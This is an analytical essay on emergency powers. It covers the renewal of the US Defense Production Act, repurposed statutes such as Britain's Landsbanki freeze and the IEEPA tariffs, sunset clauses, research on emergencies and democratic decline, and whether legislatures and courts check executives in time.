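All four titles that lapsed did so before the armistice of July 1953. The same Congress was dealing with the same war, so the differences between the titles help explain why only some survived. The lapsed titles restricted what shopkeepers could charge, workers could earn and home buyers could borrow. The surviving ones mostly send business and money to industry. Inflation had also fallen by then, so price controls had lost their purpose, but this doesn't explain why Congress kept the subsidies.

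Since 1950 Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times, including when the government had little use for them. Levin finds no sign that any president used Title III between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s.

Periodic renewal was meant to make Congress reconsider whether it still needed the Defense Production Act, but it also gave members regular chances to expand the law. The original definition of "national defense" covered the armed forces, atomic energy and military aid to allies. By 1992 it included energy production and space. Congress added emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection of critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. After the hurricanes of 2017, officials used Title I of the Act to issue 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months. They used it in 2020 to buy 30,000 ventilators from General Motors and in 2022 to relieve a shortage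 of baby formula.

Biden also used Title III to support clean energy. The law allowed this, as Farber (2026) points out in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, although some members of Congress opposed it as an abuse of a defense law.

Trump has used the same title for fossil fuels. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces the money to $1 billion that Republicans put in a July 2025 budget law, with no written instructions for spending it. The Energy Department has set aside up to $425 million of it for 13 coal-fired power plants and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. In October 2026 it announced $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The local congressman, a Republican in one of the country's closest races, attended the announcement. Vice President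 JD Vance announced support for a Texas oil refinery while campaigning there for a Senate candidate. The government says these projects will strengthen energy security and lower prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* reports that experts doubt the refinery money will lower fuel prices much.

The timing looks political, though some of the projects may still be worthwhile. Using the Act for energy is harder to call repurposing, because Congress itself included energy in the definition of national defense. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critical essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidize favored industries. That seems accurate, and Congress has had dozens of chances to stop the practice.

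The munitions program of 2026 is much closer to what Congress had in mind in 1950. The war with Iran had run down American weapons stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). On 11 June Trump wrote to the secretary of defense that conditions existed "which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). The phrase comes from the Act's section on voluntary agreements, which let competing firms cooperate with some protection from antitrust law. That section is one of the few with no expiry date.

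Congress gave the Defense Production Act's main fund about $952 million over the 2010s. For the 2027 fiscal year alone, the Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion, including $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Will it expire in December?

*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) records two lapses of the Act in the past forty years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991, so the United States fought the Gulf War without most of the Act in force. Officials used other laws to speed up orders, and Congress later renewed the Act retroactively. The second lasted from October to November 2025.

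Congress has since passed three short extensions of the Defense Production Act, to January, September and December 2026. The latest is a single sentence in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) that replaces one date with another. Few members probably based their vote on it, since it sits between provisions on the Food for Peace program and fees for regulating chemicals, in a bill to keep the government funded. The Senate passed the whole package 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

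The Act expires on 11 December 2026, and as of the start of the month Congress had not renewed it. Government funding runs out on the same day. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the most likely outcome is another stopgap lasting until February or March. The stopgap will probably extend the Act too, since the Act has support in both parties. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Tim Scott, a Republican, co-sponsored its renewal in December 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, 2025). The administration has another reason to want it extended, because Trump counts it among the existing laws he could use against threats from AI (Phillips, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, 2026).

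In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a more serious renewal, a bill that would extend the Act to 2031 and let the president use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would limit him less than it appears to, because he can declare a national emergency on his own. The bill would also let the government spend more than $50 million on some kinds of project without first getting an act of Congress.

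### Repurposing: an Icelandic bank and a world of tariffs

On the morning of 8 October 2008, the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, an Icelandic bank that had just failed. About 300,000 people in Britain had more than £4 billion in its online savings accounts, and ministers feared that Iceland would look after its own depositors first. The order took effect ten minutes after the Treasury made it, and Parliament received it later that morning. For a while the Treasury's website listed the bank alongside al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and more than 80,000 people signed an Icelandic petition protesting that they were not terrorists.

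Yet this part of the Act does not require a link to terrorism. The Treasury needed only to believe, on reasonable grounds, that someone abroad had harmed or was likely to harm the British economy. Ministers had taken the power from a 1964 law, which had made some Second World War regulations permanent, and updated it in the urgent bill that followed 9/11. By the letter of the Act, using it on a bank was not repurposing, though few members of Parliament in 2001 can have expected it. The bank's estate had repaid the British claims in full by 2016, but nobody knows how much money the freeze kept in the country.

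The emergency tariffs of 2025 have a similar origin. The third title of the First War Powers Act, the one with no end date, let the president "regulate" the importation of foreign-owned property. Richard Nixon's lawyers used that wording to defend his 1971 surcharge of 10 percent on imports, and an appeals court accepted the argument. In 1977 Congress moved these powers into a new peacetime law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which required an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad but kept the wording about importation.

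For nearly fifty years, presidents used the 1977 law for sanctions but never for tariffs. In early 2025, Trump used it to tax imports from Canada, Mexico and China, citing drugs and migration. In April he extended the tariffs to almost every country, citing trade deficits, which the United States had been running since the 1970s. Importers had paid about $133 billion in these tariffs by mid-December.

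On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. The dissenters thought it did, and cited Nixon's surcharge. As in the steel seizure case, the majority had to decide only what Congress had authorized, not whether a fifty-year-old trade deficit was an emergency. The same day, Trump turned to a 1974 trade law that allows tariffs of up to 15 percent for 150 days unless Congress extends them.

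The tariffs are the clearer case of repurposing. A court could stop them, but Parliament had written the freezing power so broadly that judges had few limits to enforce.

### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can let an expiring power lapse, whereas ending a declared emergency against the president's wishes takes 67. Existing studies, mostly of counter-terrorism laws, suggest that this difference, though large on paper, matters less in practice.

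Britain's Parliament took under two days to pass the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act was meant to last six months, but Parliament renewed or replaced it for 26 years, then put much of it into a permanent law in 2000. Sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent. The political scientist John Finn, who examined expiry clauses in 2010, doubted that they produce the fresh deliberation their supporters promise. Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams reached a similar view of Australia's anti-terrorism laws in 2012. Some of those laws had expiry dates ten years away, too distant to hold attention.

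Parliaments can easily keep renewing a power that is never used, because it has no victims to campaign against it and a minister can always say that it may be needed one day. From 2003, for example, Australia's security service could obtain a warrant to detain people for questioning. It never used the detention power, but Parliament kept renewing it until 2020.

Sunset clauses sometimes end powers, as with Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, but usually when determined opponents are already waiting for the expiration date. They can also improve a power that survives. When Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act in 2006, it ordered the audits that exposed the FBI's misuse of national security letters. But legislators are more willing to vote for a broad law if they are promised it is temporary, and if they then renew it by habit, the clause has done more harm than good. These studies can't show how often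 that happens, because legislatures tend to put sunset clauses on the powers that worry them most.

### What the powers that ended had in common

| Power | Outcome | Visible end point | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price control | Mostly ended in 1946 | Victory | Businesses, and shoppers facing shortages |
| England's lockdown rules | Ended in 2022 | Vaccines and fewer deaths | Nearly everyone |
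| Bulk phone records | Ended in 2015 | None | Nearly everyone, unknowingly until 2013 |
| Defense Production Act subsidies | In force | Armistice in 1953 | Taxpayers, a little each |
| Iran emergency | In force | Hostages freed in 1981 | Mainly people and firms abroad |
| Force authorization of 2001 | In force | None | Soldiers and people abroad |

A visible end to an emergency helps end the powers it created, because it gives opponents a date on which to ask for them back. It isn't enough, since some powers outlasted the Korean armistice and the return of the hostages. Whether a power hurts organized interests seems to matter more. Businesses and unions fought the wage and price controls of both the 1940s and the 1950s, and restaurants and airlines lobbied against COVID-19 restrictions. No comparable group lobbies against a subsidy that costs each taxpayer a few dollars, while the firms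 that receive it have a strong reason to defend it.

Secrecy delays this process, as it did with the phone records program, which Congress ended within two years of its exposure. Six cases picked with hindsight can't prove any of this, and some powers don't fit the pattern. British identity cards, for example, burdened most people very little, but the government scrapped them after one motorist went to court.

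For an emergency power to end with the emergency, the harm it does also has to fall on people whose support politicians need. By May 1944 Roosevelt's own officials were telling him that there was no longer a military reason to keep Japanese Americans away from the West Coast. He waited until after the November election to let them go home.

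## Do emergency powers cause democratic decline across countries?

Most of the emergency powers covered so far belonged to American and British governments. Both countries remained democracies, so these cases are a poor guide to the worst outcome, in which a leader uses an emergency to escape democratic control permanently. Researchers have looked for this outcome in data on dozens of democracies and hundreds of emergencies. Democracies decline more often under a state of emergency, but it is much less clear that the emergency causes the decline.

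### The 75 percent figure

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney examined 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that these democracies were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They measured erosion with ratings from the V-Dem Institute, which asks more than 3,000 experts to judge matters such as the fairness of elections, the independence of courts and the limits on the executive.

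In Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), the two political scientists described using ratings that showed 54 cases over about forty years in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most, elected leaders gradually removed the limits on their own power. The researchers combined the ratings with two sources of data on declared emergencies and adjusted for other influences on democracy, including economic development and inequality.

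An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019), put the increase at 59 percent. Both versions cover 60 democracies over the same years, so the 16-point difference probably comes from how the researchers coded the data or built the model. The estimate is rough if such choices can change it that much.

A relative increase is also hard to interpret without a base rate. Suppose that 2 percent of democracies begin a serious decline in a normal year, roughly the rate implied by 54 declines in 60 democracies over four decades. A 75 percent increase would raise this to 3.5 percent, or one or two extra declines a year for every 100 democracies under a state of emergency. Over ten years, the chance of decline would be 30 percent under a continuous emergency, compared with 18 percent without one. On these numbers, a short emergency adds little risk, but one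 that a government keeps renewing adds a lot.

Lührmann and Rooney also found that when a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the democracy collapsed in 86 percent of cases. That is only slightly higher than the overall rate, since about 80 percent of democracies collapse once any substantial decline has begun.

### More power and more deaths

Nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, on the theory that a government with extra powers can save more lives. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt tested that theory in *Emergencies* (2021), using natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. Disasters suit this test because a government can't create an earthquake as an excuse for taking power.

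They scored each constitution on two scales. One measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, which depends on who declares it, who has to approve it and how many grounds the constitution allows. The other measures what the executive gains from declaring one, such as the power to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, seize property or censor the press.

Among disasters that affected the same number of people, more people died where the executive stood to gain more from declaring an emergency. The power to suspend basic rights seems to explain most of this difference. How easily an emergency could be declared had no consistent effect on deaths, but easier declaration was associated with greater damage to human rights.

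Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect this result. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power, while putting less effort into rescue. After a hurricane in the early 1930s, for example, Rafael Trujillo used the disaster to declare martial law in the Dominican Republic and impose "emergency taxes", and he went on to rule as a dictator for three decades.

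But the researchers also found that the extra deaths appeared whether or not the government declared an emergency, which counts against the pretext theory. If leaders had been using their new powers instead of rescuing people, the extra deaths should be concentrated where they had declared one. Perhaps countries that write such generous provisions also tend to have governments that are bad at rescue work. The researchers adjusted for income, region and type of government, and found no sign that disaster-prone countries write stronger provisions, but they could not adjust for everything. Their measure of severity is also imperfect, because a government that evacuates a coast well may record many people as affected and few as dead.

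The study is therefore better evidence that broad powers fail to save lives than that they cause deaths. Research on the pandemic also supports the first claim. In *Worth the Sacrifice*, Maerz, Lührmann and colleagues found no relationship between COVID-19 death rates and how far governments violated democratic standards in their emergency measures.

### Unlawful emergencies

Governments also break their own emergency rules. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, collected 853 declarations and classified 115 of them, or 13 percent, as unlawful. A government can violate the constitution by declaring an emergency improperly, ignoring the rules while it lasts, or keeping it in force longer than the constitution permits. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and more common in autocracies than in democracies.

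Surprisingly, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more unlawful emergencies where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Governments may skip a vote they expect to lose, or an extra requirement may simply create another way to break the law. Either way, adding a check to a constitution doesn't guarantee that governments will observe it.

The pandemic was unusual in that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, according to *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026). The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those whose constitutions had more permissive emergency provisions. This may be partly because democracies have more detailed procedures to break when acting in a hurry than dictatorships with few legal limits, though that would not explain the effect of permissive provisions. An unlawful emergency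 does not necessarily mean that a democracy is failing, since a careful country can commit a procedural breach and correct it.

### Cause or symptom?

Lührmann and Rooney's association between states of emergency and democratic decline has at least two possible explanations besides emergencies causing the decline. Leaders who already intend to weaken democracy may declare more emergencies, in which case their intention causes both the declarations and the decline. A grave crisis, such as a civil conflict or an economic collapse, could also cause both.

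Turkey fits all three accounts. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency, under which his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. The emergency powers mattered because they let him issue decrees with the force of law. But the coup attempt was also a real crisis, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how his party had already tightened its control over the media and the courts before the attempt.

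The institute compares Turkey with Hungary, Venezuela, India and South Korea, and concludes that emergency powers sped up democratic decline. But it chose only countries that had declined, so the comparison can show how emergencies contribute to decline but not how often they do. Attempts to use emergency powers can also fail. In South Korea, President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but large crowds and parliamentary staff helped stop him that night, and he later lost his office.

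Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, found that weak democracies were the most likely to declare a state of emergency in the first half of 2020, when 101 of the 180 countries they studied did so. They argue that this is because dictators already have most of the powers they would gain, while governments in solid democracies would lose more support by declaring an emergency. If weak democracies are also the most likely to decline, which seems a safe assumption, then emergencies and decline would be correlated even if emergencies did no harm.

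The severity of the outbreak explains much less. Lundgren and colleagues found no significant link between declarations and a country's COVID-19 deaths, and 50 countries declared an emergency before anyone there had died of the disease. Declaring that early doesn't prove bad faith, because a government that waits for deaths acts too late. Many governments seem to have copied their neighbors. For example, most South American countries declared emergencies, while hardly any in South Asia did. A leader who copies the neighbors is less likely to be acting on a private plan, so these cases could help researchers separate the effect of an emergency from the leader's intentions. The test would be imperfect because neighbors often share political trends too.

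The most useful clue comes from comparing types of emergency. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions*, a study of consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018, found that emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, while those declared over domestic man-made events were. If the powers themselves caused most of the decline, we should see some decline after natural disasters too. This suggests that the political conflict, or what the leader wants from it, matters more than the declaration. But disaster emergencies may also be shorter and narrower, which would make them safer too. Peltz found abuse less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

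Emergencies probably speed up a decline that has other causes more often than they start one. Lührmann and Rooney's first title may have fit the evidence better than their second, because it compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and still make the patient worse.

### Why the pandemic did not settle the question

COVID-19 looked like a natural experiment, because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few months and about half declared an emergency. In April 2020, *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) classified 48 countries as at high risk of democratic decline and another 34 as at medium risk. It based each country's rating on its worst violation of democratic standards, such as restricting the media or suspending parliament indefinitely, and raised the rating one level if the country's democracy was already declining.

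In *Pandemic Backsliding*, V-Dem researchers Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) followed 144 countries for fifteen months and sorted them by how badly their emergency measures violated those standards.

| Violations | Countries, April–June 2020 | Countries, April–June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 34 |
| Minor | 31 | 49 |
| Moderate | 59 | 42 |
| Major | 37 | 19 |

The researchers concluded that the worst fears had not come true. Alizada, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Autocratization Turns Viral*, likewise found that the pandemic had only a limited direct effect on democracy in 2020, and that most of the severe violators were already autocracies. Most elections also went ahead on schedule. *Democratic health in the corona pandemic* cites a count of 80 elections postponed between February 2020 and February 2022, and about twice as many held on time.

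El Salvador was one exception. Its courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele for encouraging arbitrary arrests under the COVID-19 rules. He defied the rulings, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved.

The pandemic provides too few cases to show that emergencies are fairly harmless. Suppose that 60 of the governments that declared an emergency in 2020 were democracies. At the base rate of 2 percent, about one of them would begin a serious decline within a year, compared with about two at 3.5 percent. Nobody could detect one extra decline among all the other changes of that year, so the pandemic is consistent with Lührmann and Rooney's estimate and with no effect at all.

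### Shortcuts without a declaration

Lührmann and Rooney's estimate covers only formally declared emergencies, but many governments take emergency measures without declaring one. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different*, found that governments with strong decree powers often used them instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees during the pandemic without declaring a state of emergency, and India's government locked down the country by decree without involving parliament. In both countries, bad memories of earlier emergencies made a formal declaration unpopular.

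Britain's lockdown rules and the American bank rescue of 2008 also rested on ordinary statutes. Data on declared emergencies would therefore count them in the comparison group of countries and years with no emergency, and can't show whether such shortcuts harm democracy. If they do, the comparison understates the danger of acting in haste, but if they are mostly harmless, a 75 percent increase in risk under declared emergencies has little bearing on them.

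These studies also treat very different emergencies alike, because their main variable records only whether an emergency was in force. Hungary's enabling law and a two-week flood emergency could count equally. And a democracy rating would hardly reflect the harms from most of the shortcuts in earlier sections, such as unusable surgical gowns or a pointless database of phone records.

The lack of a declared emergency is therefore not reassuring in itself, as the Westminster Foundation for Democracy also argues. A formal process can even help. For example, a government may give formal notice that it is suspending some of its human rights obligations, as Britain did in 2001. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that such notices helped limit abuse in countries where democracy was not already declining, but did not reliably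 do so where it was.

Venezuela shows how much damage a leader can do without declaring an emergency. In 2000, its National Assembly passed a temporary law that gave Hugo Chávez most of its lawmaking power, on the ground that the country urgently needed "legal and civil security". Chávez used this power to issue 49 decrees.

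## Could legislatures and courts have acted in time?

Venezuela's National Assembly gave Chávez most of its lawmaking power by an ordinary vote. The law professors Posner and Vermeule argue that any legislature will do something similar in a serious crisis, and that judges will let it, because neither has a realistic alternative. If they are right, there is little point in asking Congress or Parliament to deliberate more during an emergency. Since 2001, legislatures have done better than Posner and Vermeule predict, but courts have often been as late as they predict.

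### The argument that they always come too late

Posner and Vermeule compare the American responses to 9/11 and to the 2008 financial crisis. They borrow their main idea from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s and 1930s who later joined the Nazi Party. Schmitt thought legislatures and courts "come too late" to crises in a modern state.

They reject what they call the Madisonian view, after James Madison, one of the main authors of the US Constitution. On that view, the president may act only after Congress has publicly debated and authorized the action. If there is no time for that, the president may act alone until Congress can meet, but must then ask for its approval, and the courts can review what he did.

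According to Posner and Vermeule, legislatures fail both before and during a crisis. Beforehand, nobody knows who would gain from an emergency law, so no group pushes for one. Once the crisis starts, hundreds of members in two chambers cannot manage it day by day. So officials act first, under whatever old statute they can find. In 1933, for example, Franklin Roosevelt closed the banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy.

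The president then asks for new powers. Congress can usually kill a proposal by doing nothing, but in a crisis voters demand action, and party leaders fear being called obstructive. Few members know enough to write a rival plan, so they amend the president's and, according to Posner and Vermeule, grant him most but not all of what he asked for.

Judges have to wait until somebody sues, and by the time they rule, the measure has usually worked or failed. If a case reaches them earlier, they lack the information to second-guess officials and fear being blamed for a disaster. A right to go to court may therefore achieve little. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (Criddle, 2010) describes Vermeule's term for this, "grey holes", which are legal standards that judges apply so gently in a crisis that only the appearance of control remains.

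Posner and Vermeule argue that politics is the main restraint on a president. After 9/11, George W. Bush claimed the constitutional power to defy statutes, but in 2008 he deferred to Congress. They attribute the change to his loss of popularity and credibility rather than to any difference in the law.

Mortenson (2014), in *Law Matters, Even to the Executive*, answers that legal rules regularly make presidents do things that neither they nor their supporters want. Posner and Vermeule could reply that a president obeys the law only because powerful people want him to, so the constraint is still political. Mortenson thinks they would then be conceding his point, because law has always worked this way. That seems right, and it fits how officials behaved in 2008, when they searched for statutes that would authorize what they wanted to do.

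The theory is also hard to refute. Posner and Vermeule say that Congress would have proved them wrong if it had rejected the bank rescue altogether, managed the purchases through its own committees, or answered 9/11 with a law limiting the president's powers in later emergencies. These outcomes are so extreme that Congress could rewrite most of a bill and still count as having handed over power.

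### What legislatures cut

*Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* (Vermeule, 2008) provides some of the best evidence that legislatures can bargain in a hurry. It examines the force authorization of September 2001, the PATRIOT Act and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006. Critics say that haste makes legislators give too much away, but Vermeule points out that it also weakens the executive. The side that needs a deal sooner has to make concessions, and a president who will be blamed for the next attack is often in more of a hurry than Congress.

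In September 2001 the White House asked Congress for standing authority to spend whatever the president thought necessary to fight terrorism, and for open-ended authority against future terrorism. Minutes before the Senate voted on the force authorization, the White House also tried to add the words "in the United States", which would have let the president use military force at home. Congress refused all three requests.

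The first draft of the PATRIOT Act would have let the attorney general detain any foreigner indefinitely on national security grounds, without court review. The final version required the government to bring charges or begin deportation within seven days, and it gave detainees a right to go to court. House Republicans also insisted on expiry dates. When a White House negotiator objected, Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, asked whether the president would veto the bill over them, and the negotiator conceded that he would not.

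Britain's Parliament provides the clearest example of a legislature cutting back the powers a government requested. After the London bombings of July 2005, Tony Blair's government wanted the police to be able to hold terrorism suspects for 90 days without charge, up from 14. In November, 49 members of Blair's own party helped defeat the proposal in the House of Commons, which settled on 28 days instead. It was Blair's first defeat there in eight years.

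Later experience suggests that 90 days was far more than the police needed. Under the new limit they held eleven people for longer than 14 days, none of them after 2007, and the limit went back to 14 days in January 2011.

Vermeule finds little sign that governments gained by asking for too much so that legislators could feel they had cut something. British MPs reached the 28-day limit by doubling the old one, and the Justice Department wrote only about a third of the provisions in the PATRIOT Act.

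But in all three cases the executive ended up with more legal power than before the attacks, and some of the cuts did not last. Government lawyers later read both American laws far more broadly than many members of Congress had expected. Legislators have the most influence while the executive is waiting for their votes, and much less once it is interpreting the law they passed.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

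Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, a proposal by a Yale law professor, would make emergency powers easy to get and hard to keep.

| Stage of the emergency | Vote needed in the legislature |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not sitting | None |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each two months after that | 80% |

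Ackerman argues that a terrorist attack seldom threatens a state's survival but does cause panic, and that the government needs extra powers mainly to prevent a second attack and reassure people. That need fades within months. Legislators who voted for the emergency could later vote to end it without seeming weak. A president who will soon need the opposition's votes would also have a reason to use the powers carefully.

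The opposition can't vote sensibly without information, so Ackerman would give it a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency. The chair would also come from the opposition, and the governing party would choose from three candidates. Ackerman would also have the government fully compensate innocent people for time spent in detention.

Ackerman's plan would reverse the present American rule, which lets a president keep a national emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Under the plan, 21 senators could end an emergency after six to eight months. In Hungary, Orbán's party could have met the plan's 60 percent threshold alone, but not the 70 percent one.

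The plan has two serious weaknesses. A government can avoid the rising majorities by passing permanent laws instead, as Congress did with much of the PATRIOT Act. Some emergencies also last longer than eight months. Under the plan, a fifth of the legislature could have ended COVID-19 measures in late 2020, just before the first vaccines arrived, or demanded favors for keeping them. Ackerman had occasional terrorist attacks in mind, and accepts that no legal design would protect civil liberties if attacks became constant.

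Other scholars distrust the idea of separate rules for emergencies. In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), a reply to Ackerman, Tribe and Gudridge complain of a "season for talk of leaving the Constitution behind".

### New Zealand's opposition-led committee

New Zealand tried something close to Ackerman's oversight committee in 2020. Its Parliament adjourned from late March to 28 April because of the lockdown. *The Epidemic Response Committee in historical context* (McKinnon, 2020) explains that on 25 March, the day before the lockdown began, all parties supported setting up a committee to question the government during the adjournment. The committee had eleven members, six of them from the opposition (New Zealand Parliament, *Epidemic Response Committee members*, 2020). Simon Bridges, the leader of the opposition, chaired it.

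The committee had held its first meeting by 31 March, according to RNZ's *The most watched committee* (2020), and broadcasters carried its hearings live. It did not delay the lockdown, which started on schedule. But it could not veto orders, so it could examine measures only as they took effect.

*Epidemic Response Committee needed now more than ever*, by the small opposition party ACT, credits the committee with exposing the shaky legal basis of the first lockdown. ACT had an interest in saying so, but in August 2020 the High Court ruled that for the first nine days the government had lacked the legal power to order people to stay at home, although the court thought the order was justified.

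In May, about seven weeks after the lockdown began, Parliament passed a law in two days to give the restrictions a firmer legal basis. The government could have sent the committee a draft in April. So even a country with unusually good scrutiny rushed a law it had time to discuss.

Gabor Hellyer judges the parliament's overall response "remarkably effective", though as one of its clerks he is not neutral. On 26 May the government moved to close the committee. In the debate, the main opposition party tried to keep it going for as long as the country's alert level required (New Zealand Parliament, 2020).

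### Breaking the law openly

The law professor Oren Gross made a more radical proposal in a 2003 article, *Chaos and Rules*. Gross argued that if officials believe a disaster leaves them no lawful option, they should break the law, say openly that they have done so, and let the public decide, through voters, legislators or juries, whether to forgive or punish them.

Gross worries that changes made to the law for an emergency will outlast it. Justice Jackson made the same point in his *Korematsu* dissent. He wrote that a commander who oversteps the Constitution creates an incident, but if judges approve it, "that passing incident becomes the doctrine of the Constitution". Under Gross's plan, the rule stays intact, and officials have a reason to hesitate before breaking it because they can't be sure of forgiveness. The usual model is Abraham Lincoln, who in 1861 raised troops and suspended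 the right to challenge detention without waiting for Congress. Congress later approved much of what he had done.

Few officials since then have been so frank. Bush kept his warrantless surveillance secret, and his lawyers later claimed that Congress had authorized it. In 2008 Congress gave the phone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, although no one had admitted a crime. The Treasury's guarantee of money market funds came closer to Gross's model, because Congress let it stand but banned a repeat. The Treasury still said it was acting under a statute, however.

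A worse problem is that the public may forgive too easily. Asking the majority for approval does little to protect an unpopular minority. In March 1942, for example, Congress readily backed the army's orders against Japanese Americans.

### Deliberating beforehand

In an essay on 9/11, Harvard professor Elaine Scarry denies that thinking and speed are opposed. She disputes the "argument from speed", which American presidents have used to justify making decisions about war without Congress. The military could not stop the plane that hit the Pentagon, although the plane had lost radio contact 55 minutes earlier. On United Flight 93, by contrast, passengers took about 23 minutes to compare reports by phone, agree on a plan, vote on it and attack the hijackers.

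The comparison is weaker than it looks. The 9/11 Commission later found that air defenders learned of the plane approaching Washington only a minute or two before it hit. Charles Knight objected at the time that nobody knew whether the passengers had caused the crash of Flight 93. The commission settled most of that doubt when it concluded that the hijackers crashed the plane because the passengers were about to overcome them. Kahn raises a more lasting objection in *Democracy Won't Help*, which is that the victims of a truck bomb or an anthrax letter have no chance to deliberate.

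In the later book *Thinking in an Emergency*, Scarry makes the more useful argument that people should deliberate before an emergency, turn their conclusions into procedures and practice them. Scarry told David Johnson of the Boston Review that surgeons stay calm in a crisis because they have mentally rehearsed nine of the ten things they need to do and have to invent only one. In a 2003 referendum, Swiss voters kept a law requiring residents to build a fallout shelter or pay toward a public one. After the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, members of neighborhood associations helped clear the rubble. They had never practiced for an earthquake, but they were used to sweeping the streets together.

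Legislatures sometimes prepare in this way, despite the weak incentives that Posner and Vermeule describe. New Zealand based much of its response to COVID-19 on two older laws, from 2002 and 2006 (Hayward, 2020). Parliament had passed the second, the Epidemic Preparedness Act, during a scare about bird flu. Parliament of Victoria's *Parliamentary scrutiny of COVID-19 legislation* explains that ministers could use the act to activate dormant provisions in other acts. Congress likewise created the FDA's emergency authorization power long before the pandemic.

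Preparation helps less when people rehearse for the wrong event. Britain's large pandemic exercise in 2016 simulated influenza, and the UK COVID-19 Inquiry later concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. An old law may also fit a new crisis badly, as the Federal Reserve found when it used a lending power to take over most of AIG.

### When American courts stepped in

| Supreme Court case | Measure began | Ruling | Gap |
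|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* | Late 2001 | June 2004 | About 2½ years |
| *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* | November 2001 | June 2006 | 4 years, 7 months |
| *Boumediene v. Bush* | January 2002 | June 2008 | 6 years, 5 months |
| Eviction ban | September 2020 | August 2021 | Almost 12 months |
| Workplace vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 69 days |

The first three cases concerned men whom the government held as enemy fighters. The Court held that the 2001 force authorization allowed the detention of Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, but that he must have a fair chance to dispute the facts behind it. In *Hamdan*, it ruled that Bush's military commissions, special courts for trying such prisoners, violated a statute and the Geneva Conventions. Congress responded with a law that approved new commissions and took away the prisoners' right to challenge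 their detention in court. In *Boumediene*, the Court restored that right for the men at Guantánamo Bay.

Posner and Vermeule correctly stress that the Court did not order anyone's release in these cases, but its rulings led to releases. The government let Hamdi go in October 2004 without charging him, on condition that he give up his citizenship. In November 2008 a federal judge finally examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene, found that it rested on a single unnamed source, and ordered his release. He had been in custody for more than seven years by the time he reached France.

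The Court moved faster during the pandemic. In September 2020 the CDC banned many evictions nationwide, arguing that homeless families would crowd together and spread the virus. It relied on the same 1944 public health law as the border order. In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the ban in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the ban was unlawful but cast the deciding vote to keep it because it was due to end within weeks. The CDC issued a new version on 3 August, and the Court blocked it 23 days later.

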